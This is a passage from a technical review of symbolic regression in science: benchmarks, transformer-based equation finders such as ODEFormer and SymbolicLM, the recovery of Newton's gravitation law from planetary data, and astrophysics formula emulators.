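La Cava, Orzechowski and colleagues (2021), in *Contemporary Symbolic Regression Methods and their Relative Performance*, built SRBench to compare programs under the same conditions. They ran 14 symbolic regression methods and 7 standard machine learning methods on its 252 problems. Most of the 130 problems with a known formula come from the Feynman database. They counted a formula as correct if it differed from the true one only by an added or a multiplied constant. This rule is more lenient than Udrescu and Tegmark's, because under it 1.9√L would count as the pendulum law.

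On physics data without noise, AI Feynman found the exact formula 53% of the time, compared with 27% for the next best method. Other methods overtook it at higher noise levels. It also did much worse here than in its developers' own test, even though most of the equations were the same and the scoring rule was easier. Part of the reason may be that its developers knew how to set it up.

Nobody knows the formula for the other 122 problems, so La Cava and colleagues could only measure how well each model predicted new data and how large it was. Operon came first and AI Feynman came last. Operon predicted better than gradient boosting, a standard method that adds up many small decision trees, and its models were smaller. AI Feynman probably did poorly because data of this kind rarely have exact symmetries for it to find.

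Operon's result is good evidence that a formula can be as accurate as a black-box model on ordinary tables of data. It is weaker evidence that people can read the formula, because a formula can be far smaller than a boosted model with hundreds of trees and still be too long to understand.

### How measurement stands in 2026

Imai Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues (2025), in *Call for Action*, nearly doubled the number of methods in SRBench, to 25 according to Cava Lab's *SRBench* site, and asked other researchers to help keep the benchmark up to date. SRBench's formulas are public, so developers can tune their programs on them, and language models may have memorised them.

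Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SymbolicArena*, gathered 664 problems with known formulas from SRBench and seven other collections. Running every method on all of them takes a lot of computation, so they looked for 50 that would give nearly the same ranking. They ran four quite different programs on all 664 and used the results to choose problems that separate good programs from bad ones and cover the range of formulas and difficulty. Nine programs run on both sets ranked almost the same, with correlations of 0.98 on data from the training range and 0.97 outside it. Three of the nine had played no part in choosing the problems, which makes the agreement more convincing. At least 24 of the 50 problems are Feynman equations, some rearranged to solve for a different variable.

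They then ran 15 programs on the 50 problems for three hours each, without noise. (AI Feynman was not among them.) Scores run from 0 to 100, and these are six of the 15:

| Program | Fit within the training range | Fit outside it | Symbolic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| iMCTS (tree search) | 78 | 73 | 42 |
| PySR (genetic programming) | 70 | 66 | 45 |
| FePySR (hybrid) | 60 | 55 | 48 |
| SymbolFit (genetic programming) | 59 | 48 | 30 |
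| RAG-SR (hybrid) | 49 | 35 | 21 |
| DSO (neural network proposes formulas) | 39 | 34 | 43 |

The fit scores use a logarithmic scale on which a tenfold smaller error adds about 7 points, so the difference between a program's fit score and its symbolic score is meaningless. The rankings can be compared, and they differ. DSO fits the data far worse than iMCTS but scores slightly higher on finding the right formula. The symbolic score gives full marks for the correct formula and up to half marks for a wrong one that resembles it. FePySR had the best symbolic score of the 15 programs, 48, so it found the correct formula less than half the time, on clean data with a known answer. The scores should be read with caution because Zhang and colleagues did not tune the programs and used a language model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, to judge whether each formula matched the true one.

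Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues (2026) consider accuracy on data from the same range a poor test of discovery, so their benchmark, *ERBench*, scores programs mainly on whether they recover the true formula. A polynomial they fitted to the first 35 minutes of an object's cooling fails outside that range, like the cubic for the pendulums, and predicts that the object will be colder than the room. Testing outside the range is better but can still miss real differences. At x = 1,000, the formulas x² and x² + log x differ by about 7 parts in a million, so slightly noisy data there cannot distinguish them, even if the extra term matters to the science. *ERBench* also varies the number of data points and their range and distribution, and keeps its test formulas secret so that nobody can tune a program to them. Kahlmeyer and colleagues report that every known type of algorithm recovers fewer formulas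 as the formulas get longer.

A program that reliably finds known laws is a good candidate for finding unknown ones only if the test formulas resemble the unknown laws. A computer generates ERBench's secret formulas, and AI Feynman did much worse on arbitrary formulas than on formulas from physics. A program that exploits the regularities of physics could therefore score badly on ERBench and still be the best choice for a physicist. A program that scores well on ERBench can also do poorly on physics data. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) describes a test of 12 methods on 28 data sets from cosmology, in which most did poorly.

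## ODEFormer and other transformers trained to write down equations

PySR, SINDy and AI Feynman start from scratch on each new dataset, even if they have just solved a nearly identical problem. Biggio, Bendinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Symbolic Regression that Scales*, proposed doing most of the computation once, in advance. They generated millions of formulas, calculated data from each, and trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, to produce the formula from the data. The trained network can turn a new table of numbers into a formula in seconds.

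### Training on made-up formulas

The training data are easy to produce because they require no measurements. A program builds a random expression tree, picks random constants and inputs, and calculates the outputs. Each training example pairs a formula with its table of inputs and outputs.

The network builds the formula one token at a time. A token is an item from a fixed vocabulary, such as a variable or a plus sign. Operators come before the things they apply to, so the formula needs no brackets. At each step the network assigns a probability to every possible token, given the data and the tokens so far. Training raises the probability of the correct one.

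Biggio and colleagues' network, NeSymReS, leaves out the constants. For the pendulum law it should produce the skeleton C√L, where C stands for any number. BFGS, a standard numerical optimiser, then adjusts C to fit the data. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) gives the usual reason for fitting constants separately, that a limited vocabulary cannot express them precisely. The program keeps up to 32 likely skeletons, fits the constants of each, and returns the formula that best matches the data.

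The training set held 10 million skeletons, each with at most three variables and three constants. Training took three days on one graphics card. On the 52 Feynman equations with up to three variables, NeSymReS matched a standard genetic programming package's best accuracy and got there more than a thousand times faster. But all 52 skeletons were also in the training set, though with other constants and inputs. NeSymReS also beat the older methods at most computing budgets on 200 formulas that Biggio and colleagues kept out of training, but these came from the same random generator as the training set.

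### Putting the constants back

Kamienny, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end symbolic regression with transformers*, identified two problems with skeletons. Formulas that share a skeleton can have very different graphs, so the skeleton alone gives the network poor guidance during training. An optimiser can also get stuck if it starts from bad constants. Their model therefore produces the constants as well. It rounds each to four significant digits and splits it into a sign, the digits and a power of ten, so 2.006√L becomes the six tokens mul, +, 2006, E-3, sqrt, L. BFGS then refines the constants, starting from the network's values. (*SymFormer* (2022) describes another transformer that produces symbols and constants together.)

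Their example uses data from the formula sin(10x)·exp(0.1y):

| Method | Formula returned |
|---|---|
| Skeleton, then fitted constants | −sin(1.7x)·(0.059y + 0.19) |
| Full formula, no refinement | sin(9.9x)·exp(0.1y) |
| Full formula, constants refitted from a random start | −sin(0.095x)·exp(0.27y) |
| Full formula, constants refined from the network's values | sin(10x)·exp(0.1y) |

On a large set of test formulas, the skeleton method predicted values to within 0.1% in 17% of cases. The full-formula model did so in 9% of cases, because its constants were slightly off, and in 29% after those constants were refined. It accepts up to ten variables. On the 119 Feynman problems in SRBench, it ranked fourth for accuracy, measured by how closely its formulas predicted values rather than whether they recovered the original equations. It ran far faster than the best genetic programs.

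### ODEFormer

d'Ascoli, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *ODEFormer*, extended the approach to systems that change over time. ODEFormer takes the record of a single run, such as repeated counts of predators and prey, and returns one differential equation for each variable. An earlier transformer, described in *Predicting Ordinary Differential Equations with Transformers* (2023), handled only one variable. That rules out oscillation, because a quantity whose rate of change depends only on its present value can never turn back.

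To make a training example, the generator picks between one and six variables and builds a random equation for each from sums, products, sines, reciprocals and squares. It solves the system from a random starting point and records the variables' values at 50 to 200 moments. It discards runs in which any variable exceeds 100, along with nine in ten of the runs that quickly settle down, which would otherwise dominate the data. It then adds random noise with a standard deviation of up to 10% of each reading and deletes up to half of the points. Training used about 50 million examples and took three days on one graphics card.

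To test ODEFormer, d'Ascoli and colleagues assembled ODEBench, a set of 63 known systems with one to four variables, mostly from a textbook by Steven Strogatz. It includes models of epidemics, lasers and chemical reactions, and four of the systems are chaotic. They tested six noise levels, each with all the data points and with half of them removed, and compared ODEFormer with eight other methods, including PySR and SINDy, which they tuned separately for every run. A result counted as a success if its R² exceeded 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

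ODEFormer had the highest average score. PySR occasionally beat it on very clean data, but ODEFormer's lead grew as the data got worse. ODEFormer took seconds, while every other method except SINDy took minutes. Seven of the eight other methods had to estimate rates of change from the data, which magnifies noise. ODEFormer does not, and this probably explains part of its lead on noisy data. The comparison left out the weak form of SINDy, which also avoids those estimates.

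These scores measure how well the equations reproduce the run that the program received. d'Ascoli and colleagues also solved each equation from a new starting point and compared the result with the true system, and every method's success rate fell by about half. For example, suppose a population grows according to dx/dt = 0.5x(1 − x/1000). Starting from 2, it reaches 8.9 after three time units, and the simpler equation dx/dt = 0.5x gives almost exactly the same curve. Starting from 800, the true population reaches about 950, but the simpler equation predicts about 3,600. Generating more candidates for each dataset improved ODEFormer's fit to the observed run but hardly changed its success from new starting points.

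ODEFormer also needs measurements of every variable, cannot combine several runs of the same system, and performs poorly on chaotic systems, as did every other method in the test. *Al-Khwarizmi* (2025) reports that its system, built on general-purpose AI models, found 60% more equations with R² above 0.99 in a comparison that included ODEFormer.

### Data unlike the training set

A network that has learned from made-up data may fail on data that look different. Voigt, Kahlmeyer and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Generalization in Pre-Trained Symbolic Regression*, measured this on 144 formulas from SRBench. For each formula they drew data from the range of inputs on which the network had trained, from a smaller range inside it, and from a range entirely outside it. NeSymReS, for instance, had trained on inputs between −10 and 10, so pendulum lengths recorded in centimetres would fall outside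 its range. The table gives the percentage of true formulas recovered:

| Program | Training range | Smaller range inside it | Outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeSymReS | 31 | 24 | 4 |
| SymFormer | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Kamienny's model | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kamienny's model plus search (TPSR) | 35 | 32 | 6 |
| PySR | 45 | 44 | 40 |
| Exhaustive search of short formulas | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Polynomial regression | 13 | 13 | 13 |

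NeSymReS cannot accept more than three variables, which lowers its score here. On a subset limited to three variables, it recovered 62% of the formulas within its training range but only 8% outside it. Even on familiar inputs, NeSymReS and TPSR recovered almost no formulas with more than eight operators, compared with nearly 80% of those with up to four. Voigt and colleagues develop search programs themselves, but their most successful example is PySR, which they did not write.

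The zeros for Kamienny's model are surprising given its good predictions. Voigt and colleagues attribute them to the way it rescales data. The program shifts and scales every input to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If x has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, the network receives z = (x − 3)/2 and has to write x² as 4z² + 12z + 9. If it writes 4.01 instead of 4, converting back to x gives 1.0025x² − 0.015x + 0.0225, which predicts well but is not x².

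The model's formulas are also so flexible that a good fit means little. Voigt and colleagues took one formula the model had produced for a two-variable physics problem and refitted its 12 constants to the other two-variable problems. The average R² was 0.989, compared with 0.996 for a cubic polynomial with ten constants. The reused formulas fitted much less well on problems with three or four variables.

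Another test used only the formula y = x². Small shifts of the inputs stopped all four transformers from recovering it, and small amounts of noise stopped nearly all of them. This result may not apply to ODEFormer, which was not among the programs tested and was trained on noisy data.

Researchers disagree about whether bigger training sets would help. Biggio and colleagues found that accuracy kept rising as they increased the training set from 10,000 skeletons to 10 million, and they expected the trend to continue. Voigt and colleagues trained their own models and concluded that more data, or more varied data, would be unlikely to solve the problem. Both findings can be true, because training on more formulas from one generator can improve results on that generator's formulas without preparing the network for anything else. The second finding matters more to scientists, since their data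 don't come from a generator.

### Adding search back

Researchers have also tried adding some search back when the network generates a formula. *Transformer-based Planning for Symbolic Regression* (2023) introduced TPSR, which combines Kamienny's model with Monte Carlo tree search. TPSR tries several possible next tokens, completes a formula from each, scores the formulas on fit and brevity, and searches further from the beginnings that score well.

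As the table shows, search raised the recovery rate of Kamienny's model from 0 to 35% without changing the network, so the network contains useful information about formulas that its first answers do not show. But outside the training range the rate fell to 6%, far below the 35% of an exhaustive search with no training, so the network's suggestions steer the search away from the right formulas there.

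### SymbolicLM

Yao, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SymbolicLM*, train Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose language model, to do symbolic regression. Their training set, PhysSymbArena, contains 160,000 formulas with data, 1.8 billion tokens in all. The formulas are random and don't describe real phenomena, but the generator labels their variables with physical quantities and keeps only labels whose units are consistent, so it never adds a length to a mass.

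The model first learns to copy the correct formulas. Then, in reinforcement learning, it generates eight candidates for each problem, and training favours those with higher rewards. A candidate gets no reward if it is an invalid formula or has inconsistent units. Otherwise its reward depends on how closely its structure resembles the true one, whether its skeleton matches exactly, and how well it fits the data. On a new problem, the trained model also receives its five best attempts so far and revises or recombines them, while BFGS fits the constants.

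On PhysSymbArena's test problems, Yao and colleagues measured the share of formulas whose largest error stayed within a set tolerance. The original Qwen3-8B scored 1%. Training on examples raised this to 44%, reinforcement learning to 46%, and repeated revision to 55%, compared with 51% for PySR. The physical labels made little difference, as a version trained without them scored 43.0% and one trained with them scored 43.8%.

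The paper's introduction reports that SymbolicLM found the exact skeleton for 69 of the 119 Feynman problems in SRBench (57.98%). A skeleton can match even when the constants are wrong, and the paper gives no skeleton-match figure for any other program. It compares SymbolicLM with rivals on the tolerance score, which it calls symbolic recovery although a wrong formula can pass. SymbolicLM scored 64.7% and PySR 63.9%, a difference of one equation.

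Qwen3-8B had also probably seen the Feynman equations in its original training text. A benchmark that presents equations in transformed, less familiar forms gives better evidence, and on it SymbolicLM scored 41% to PySR's 34%. Yao and colleagues report no test on input ranges unlike those in training, where the earlier transformers failed.

### What a generated formula is worth as evidence

These networks usually produce a well-formed formula whether or not the data support one, so their proposing a formula is very weak evidence that it is true. d'Ascoli and colleagues call such methods "hypothesis generators" and say that their output needs experimental verification. Existing proofs that a single run of a system can determine its equation assume a complete, noise-free record and cover only certain kinds of equation. Because the formula is explicit, a scientist can easily test it by starting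 the system from a different initial state and comparing the result with the prediction.

The training set also influences which formula comes out when several fit equally well. Biggio and colleagues see this as an advantage, because users can train on the kinds of formula they expect in their field. But a user who downloads a trained model inherits someone else's choices. d'Ascoli and colleagues chose ODEFormer's operators when they built the generator, and left out the logarithm, although they say that the model, unlike its rivals, needs no prior knowledge of which operators to use. ODEBench includes Gompertz's law of tumour growth, which contains a logarithm. Given a growth curve that follows this law, ODEFormer would almost certainly return a different formula without warning, as SINDy does when its library lacks a term.

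## Newton's law of gravitation recovered from planetary orbits

ODEFormer's network trains on millions of made-up equations and then generates one for new data. Another way to combine neural networks with symbolic regression is to train a network on the data under study and then search for a formula that reproduces what it has learned. Miles Cranmer and colleagues set out this method, distillation into a formula, in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020). They build the network from separate parts with physical roles, such as computing the force between two particles. After training, they fit a formula to each part and replace the part with it. They also used the method to find a new formula for dark matter, but a known law makes a better test because anyone can check the answer. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022), Lemos,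 Jeffrey and colleagues used it to look for the law of gravitation in the motions of the solar system.

### Learning the forces and the masses

The team took the positions and velocities of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and every moon heavier than 10¹⁸ kilograms) from NASA's HORIZONS service, at 30-minute intervals from 1980 to the start of 2013. They trained the network on the first 30 years, about one orbit of Saturn, and validated it on the last three. They did not give it the bodies' masses.

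Symbolic regression on the raw data would have been hopeless. The Earth's acceleration is the sum of the pulls of 30 other bodies, and a formula for that sum has about 300 nodes even if each unknown mass counts as a single constant. The law for one pair of bodies has only 13 nodes, but nobody can observe the pull of one body separately from the rest.

A graph neural network, which treats bodies as points and pairs of bodies as links, gets around this. For each pair, it takes the displacement between the two bodies and one adjustable number for each body, and returns a force. The program applies this force to one body and its opposite to the other. It adds up the 30 forces on each body and divides by that body's number to get an acceleration. Training adjusts the network and the numbers together until the accelerations match the data, so each number acts as a mass. The team fixed the Sun's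 number at 1, because multiplying all the forces and masses by the same factor would leave the accelerations unchanged.

On the validation years, the squared relative error of the accelerations was about 0.2%, so a typical acceleration was off by 4 or 5%. Simulated orbits followed the real ones for several months and then drifted away. The learned masses were off by 9.1% on average, and the worst estimates were for bodies that hardly affect the others. A heavier planet is pulled more strongly but is also harder to move, so its mass cancels out of its own motion and affects only the motion of other bodies. Mercury and Venus have no moons, which makes their masses hard to estimate.

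### How PySR finds and picks a formula

Lemos and colleagues then used PySR, the genetic programming package that Cranmer develops. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*, it keeps 40 separate populations of 1,000 formulas by default, which start as short random expressions such as 3.2 + x. To choose a parent, PySR draws 12 formulas at random and picks the best with a probability of 90%. If it doesn't pick the best, it picks the next best with the same probability, and so on. It then mutates a copy of the chosen formula, though about one step in a hundred recombines two chosen formulas instead.

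Two features keep PySR's search from settling too early on one kind of formula. Each new formula replaces the oldest in the population, whereas many genetic programs replace the worst. PySR also accepts some mutations that worsen the fit, more often at the start of each round than at the end.

After 300,000 such steps, PySR simplifies the formulas algebraically and fits their constants with BFGS. It delays simplification because a useless formula can be one step from a useful one. For example, x·x − x·x simplifies to 0, but changing one x to y gives x·x − x·y. The populations then exchange some members before the next round. Throughout, PySR records the most accurate formula it has found at each complexity. It also penalises complexities that are overrepresented in the population, so that it keeps exploring both short and long formulas.

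To pick one formula from the Pareto front, PySR gives each a score for how much it improves on the next simpler one:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\ln(\text{previous error}) - \ln(\text{error})}{\text{complexity} - \text{previous complexity}}$$

where the error is the mean squared error. In the pendulum example, going from the constant to L + 0.88 earns a score of about 2, and going from there to the square-root law earns more than 7. The score is a numerical version of looking for the cliff, and it can miss. *An Empirical Investigation of Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression for Dynamical Systems* (2026) marks the highest-scoring formula in its PySR results separately from the one closest to the true equation.

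Cranmer tested PySR on nine laws that scientists first found from data, and it recovered seven of them in all five attempts, including Newton's law of gravitation. It never found Planck's radiation law or the Rydberg formula for the wavelengths of hydrogen. An attempt counted as a success if the true law appeared anywhere on the Pareto front, so the test did not measure how well PySR's score picks the true law from the front. Cranmer also judged the results by eye, and he notes that he was more likely to run his own program smoothly than other programs.

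### The formula and the refitted masses

Lemos and colleagues gave PySR 500 examples of the forces that the network had computed. The inputs were the two learned masses, the three components of the displacement **r**, and the distance r. PySR could add, subtract, multiply and divide. It tested more than 100 million formulas, and the highest score went to

$$\vec{F} = -\frac{G M_1 M_2}{r^3}\,\vec{r}$$

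This is Newton's law, since the vector **r** divided by r³ has length 1/r². The fitted value of G was close to the true one. As a separate check, the team simulated three years of orbits with each leading candidate, and this formula had the smallest errors.

They then replaced the network with the formula and fitted the masses again. The average error in the masses fell from 9.1% to 1.6%, and the simulated orbits became as accurate as those calculated from Newton's law with the true masses. *SymTorch* (2026) describes software that makes this kind of swap routine. It replaces part of a network with a PySR formula and allows the rest to be retrained around it.

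Even before the masses were refitted, the formula predicted orbits better than the network it came from, probably because a 13-node formula is too simple to reproduce the network's irregular errors. This is good for discovery, but it also means that the formula does not describe the network exactly. Someone who read the formula to inspect the network would see the correct law and miss the errors that made the network's predicted orbits drift.

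*Distilling neural networks into equations to predict planetary instability* (2026) relies on the same effect in a problem where the correct equation is unknown. It fits PySR formulas to 10,000 outputs of a network that estimates how long a planetary system will stay stable. These formulas predicted better than ones fitted directly to the true instability times. But their units do not balance, so it is safer to read them as summaries of the network than as physical laws.

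Lemos and colleagues say that their formula should hold at any scale, while the network is accurate only for systems like those in its training data. They are right about the network, but their confidence in the formula comes from everything else physicists know about Newton's law. A new formula found in the same way would not have that support.

### How much of the law was built in

Lemos and colleagues say plainly that they could recover the law only because they had built in Newton's second and third laws and spherical symmetry. Their network contained a good deal of physics before it saw any data:

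| Part of the result | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Acceleration is force divided by mass | Built in (second law) |
| The two forces in a pair are equal and opposite | Built in (third law) |
| Forces from different bodies add up | Built in |
| Only relative position matters | Built in |
| No direction in space is special | Encouraged by rotating the data at random |
| Force is proportional to both masses | Found |
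| Force falls with the square of the distance | Found |
| The masses and the value of G | Found |

Even the product of the masses owes much to the built-in laws. In the data, the acceleration that Jupiter causes at a given distance r is the same for every body. Call it h_J(r), and call the Earth's equivalent h_E(r). By the second law, Jupiter pulls the Earth with a force m_E h_J(r). By the third law, this equals the force with which the Earth pulls Jupiter, m_J h_E(r). So

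$$\frac{h_J(r)}{m_J} = \frac{h_E(r)}{m_E}$$

and the same holds for every other pair. The ratio must then be a single function u(r), the same for all bodies, and the force is m_E m_J u(r). Symmetry makes the force point along the line between the two bodies. What remains for the search to find is u(r), a function of one variable.

The team also made the learning easier by giving the network the logarithms of the masses and distances and treating its output as the logarithm of a force. In this form, Newton's law is log F = log G + log M₁ + log M₂ − 2 log r, a linear relation that is very easy for a network to learn.

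The data were also easier to work with than raw observations. HORIZONS supplies positions calculated from orbits that NASA has fitted to observations using known physics, so the positions already depended on Newton's law.

The exponent of 2 and the masses were still real findings, and the inverse-square dependence is central to the law. But the result shows only that the method can fill in a missing force law when scientists already have the right mechanics, not that it could have found the mechanics. AI-Descartes, which derives Kepler's third law from axioms, also needs physics in advance, but its laws are supplied as explicit statements that a reader can inspect, while here they are built into the structure of a network.

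### A transformer that predicts orbits without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. The network received only a list of positions, with each coordinate rounded to one of 7,000 values, and learned to predict the next position. Its predictions on new systems had an R² above 0.9999.

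To test whether the network had learned about forces during training, they trained it a little further, or fine-tuned it, to output the force on a planet. If it had, it should need few examples. Given 1% of the true forces on the planets of our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. In a broader test, they fine-tuned it on 100 small datasets of values calculated from the planets' masses, positions and velocities, and it often gave similar answers for systems in very different states.

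Next they fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They then had PySR look for a formula that gave the network's predictions in terms of the true masses and distance. They repeated the search on five random samples, which they call galaxies:

| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂/r² |
| Galaxy 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) · 1/(1/r + m₂) |
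| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

As a control, Vafa and colleagues replaced the transformer with a simple method that is given the true state of each system and predicts the force from the two most similar known cases. PySR recovered Newton's law from this method's predictions in all five samples. They conclude that the transformer relies on piecemeal rules of thumb and behaves as if a different law held in each sample. They attribute the contrast with the solar-system result to the physics that Lemos and colleagues built into their network.

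They also ran a small test on three general-purpose language models: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five systems, they gave the models 450 positions and ten force values, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the remaining force values were poor. All three models are now more than a year old.

### What the five formulas are evidence of

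The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* says that a result like this study's would be strong evidence against the idea that today's AI models can understand the world. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, cites the study as a reason not to settle for prediction without understanding.

The formulas are weak evidence about what the network learned. Three of the five do not contain the distance. No planet in the simulations has more than a thousandth of the Sun's mass, so if the formulas use the same units, either the second or the fifth is almost constant, depending on which symbol stands for the planet. PySR returns its best formula even when there is no law to find, so five odd formulas more likely mean that the predictions followed no short law than that the network had learned five laws. The control shows that PySR can find Newton's law in accurate predictions, but not what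 it does with poor ones.

The force-strength test was also harder than it looks. The simulations leave out the planets' pull on one another, so a planet's path contains almost no information about its mass, which is needed to calculate the force. Vafa and colleagues tried to make up for this by including two force values from every test system in the fine-tuning data, but the network could use these only by memorising them. The forces also vary by a factor of more than a billion, and fine-tuning minimised the plain squared error, in which errors on the small forces count for little. Lemos and colleagues used relative errors for this reason.

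However, two of the results do not depend on the planet's mass being hidden. In the test on our own solar system, Vafa and colleagues rescaled the forces for each planet so that the largest was 1. This removes the mass, but the predictions were still poor. They also trained a new network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion should reveal both masses, and PySR still returned an incorrect formula, m₁/exp(r). The conclusion that this network had not learned to use Newton's law therefore looks sound.

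Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, suggest what the network may have learned instead. They attribute part of the failure to rounding coordinates into 7,000 separate symbols. The network treats neighbouring symbols as unrelated at the start of training, and even after training it had only a rough map of which positions were close together. They therefore trained smaller transformers on exact coordinates, adding some noise to make long predictions stable, and varied how many past positions each one received as input.

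When the network received 100 past positions, its internal values encoded the shape of the orbit almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When it received only two, they encoded the force better than the shape, with an R² of 0.999 for the force. Liu and colleagues call the 100-position network Keplerian, because it seems to fit an ellipse and continue it, and the two-position network Newtonian. The Keplerian network predicted orbits more accurately over long stretches. A network could therefore contain a correct, compact description of orbits and still produce nonsensical forces. Fitting a formula to its outputs can confirm a law the investigator already has in mind, but if the fit fails, the network may have learned a different law or none.

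Liu and colleagues' evidence has limits. Every orbit in their data has the same central mass, so their networks never had to work out a mass, and their set-up was simpler than the original study's. Limiting the network to two past positions also builds in physics, because Newton's second law implies that two closely spaced positions are enough to predict the next. Reading a quantity out of a network's internal values also does not prove that the network uses it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires knowing in advance what to look for, and they suggest adding symbolic regression to search the internal values for laws that nobody has specified.

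## New formulas for dark matter, galaxies and cosmic structure

Lemos and colleagues recovered the law of gravitation, which physicists had known for centuries. Astrophysicists have also used symbolic regression to find new formulas, probably more often than scientists in any other field. Some of these formulas replace calculations that take a lot of computing, some are scaling relations that summarise simulations, and a few are candidate laws that researchers fit directly to observations.

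| What the formula gives | Job | Fitted to | Tested on other data | Physical explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How strongly matter clumps at each scale | Shortcut | Output of a known calculation | Yes, in a realistic survey analysis | Known beforehand |
| Density around a clump of dark matter | Scaling relation | One simulation | Only on other clumps in the same simulation | Partial |
| Mass of a galaxy cluster | Scaling relation | One simulation | Yes, on other simulations | Yes, from known physics |
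| Acceleration of stars and gas in galaxies | Candidate law | Measurements of 147 galaxies | No | None |

### Shortcuts for expensive calculations

The matter power spectrum, P(k), measures how strongly matter clumps at each length scale, where a larger k means a smaller scale. Cosmologists estimate quantities such as the density of matter by comparing galaxy surveys with the P(k) predicted for different values of those quantities. One analysis needs thousands of these predictions, and a program such as CAMB has to solve a large set of coupled equations for each one.

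Bartlett, Kammerer and colleagues (2023), in *A precise symbolic emulator of the linear matter power spectrum*, replaced this calculation with a formula. They started from one that Daniel Eisenstein and Wayne Hu had derived in the late 1990s from physical arguments, and which is accurate to a few percent. They then used Operon to search for a correction F:

$$P(k) \approx P_{\text{Eisenstein–Hu}}(k) \times F(k,\ \text{cosmological parameters})$$

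The corrected formula has a typical error of 0.2% for k between 0.009 and 9 h/Mpc. It runs 950 times faster than CAMB and 36 times faster than BACCO, a neural network built for the same task. Anyone can copy the formula into any programming language, so it will still work when today's software is obsolete.

The full formula is long, but Bartlett and Pandey (2025), in *Symbolic Emulators for Cosmology*, give a shorter one of the same kind for the growth factor D, which measures how much the clumps have grown:

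$$D \approx a\,\sqrt{\frac{0.723^{2/3}+1.204}{(0.723-x)^{2/3}+1.204}}, \qquad x = -a^3\,\frac{1-\Omega_m}{\Omega_m}$$

Here a is the size of the universe relative to today and Ωₘ is the fraction of its energy that is matter. For today's universe, with a = 1 and Ωₘ = 0.3, x is −2.33 and D is 0.78. In a universe made only of matter, D would equal a, so dark energy has made the clumps 22% weaker. The formula is within 0.05% of the exact answer, which involves a special function that some software cannot compute.

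Operon found the form of this formula in ten seconds. The researchers then set the exponent to 2/3 to match the exact function's known behavior when x is large and negative, and fixed the multiplier so that D equals a in the early universe. They warn that a rerun from a different random start could return a different expression. That would be alarming if the formula were a candidate law, but it is a shortcut and only needs to be accurate and fast.

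Another of their formulas is a shortcut rather than a law, because it had to change when the range of parameters widened. The version in the 2023 paper converts between two ways of stating how strongly matter clumps, using 27 nodes and ten constants. When Bartlett and Pandey widened the range (the matter density, for example, from 0.24–0.40 to 0.1–0.5), they needed 42 nodes and 18 constants for the same conversion.

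Bartlett and Pandey also ran an analysis modelled on the Dark Energy Survey, using only symbolic formulas, and its estimates agreed with those from standard numerical methods. This is the right test for a shortcut, though they left testing against the more precise surveys now under way to future work. *syren-baryon* (2025) adds formulas for how ordinary matter changes the power spectrum. This work taught physicists little new physics, since CAMB already contained it. The 2023 paper interprets several terms of its formula physically, but much of the formula's physical content comes from Eisenstein and Hu.

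### Scaling relations fitted to simulations

Dark matter collects in clumps called halos, and galaxies form inside them. *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* asks how to predict the overdensity δ around a halo, meaning how much denser its surroundings are than average, from the masses and positions of its neighbours. Cranmer's team took 215,854 halos from one simulation of the universe, trained a graph neural network on them, and fitted formulas to its parts. Put back together, the parts give

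$$\delta_i = C_1 + \frac{e_i}{C_2 + C_3 M_i}, \qquad e_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{C_4 + M_j}{C_5 + (C_6\, r_{ij})^{C_7}}$$

where M is a halo's mass, r_ij is the distance between halos i and j, and the C's are fitted constants. In words, the program adds up the masses of the neighbours, gives nearby ones more weight, and adjusts the total for the halo's own mass.

The average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula the team wrote by hand and 0.421 for predicting a constant. The handwritten formula is a fairly weak baseline because it counts every neighbour within a fixed distance equally and ignores the rest. Some of the gain may therefore come just from letting the influence of neighbours fade with distance.

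In a second, more impressive test, the team hid the 20% of halos with δ above 1 and repeated the whole procedure, which produced the same form of expression. On the hidden halos the network's error rose from 0.063 to 0.142, while the formula's rose only from 0.081 to 0.089. But the hidden halos came from the same simulation, so the test does not show that the formula holds in a universe with, say, a different matter density.

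The team notes that the formula captures a known link between a halo's mass and its environment, and plans a detailed interpretation in a later study. They also found a version that uses velocities, which are easier to observe, instead of masses. Its error is 0.120, about the same as the handwritten formula's.

The relation for galaxy clusters came with a fuller explanation. Clusters are the heaviest objects that gravity holds together, and how many there are of each mass depends strongly on how the universe has expanded. To estimate a cluster's mass, M, astronomers use the Sunyaev–Zel'dovich effect, in which electrons in the cluster's hot gas scatter the microwave radiation left over from the Big Bang and shift its energy. The strength of the effect, Y, measures the total pressure of the electrons. If gravity alone heats the gas, the gas's temperature is proportional to M^(2/3) and its mass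 to M. Y is proportional to the product of the two, M^(5/3), so M is proportional to Y^(3/5).

Real clusters scatter around this relation. Wadekar, Thiele and colleagues (2022), in *Augmenting astrophysical scaling relations with machine learning*, looked for a correction using about 200 massive clusters from the IllustrisTNG simulation. They first used a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, to find which other properties helped to predict mass. They then gave the most useful ones to PySR, which returned

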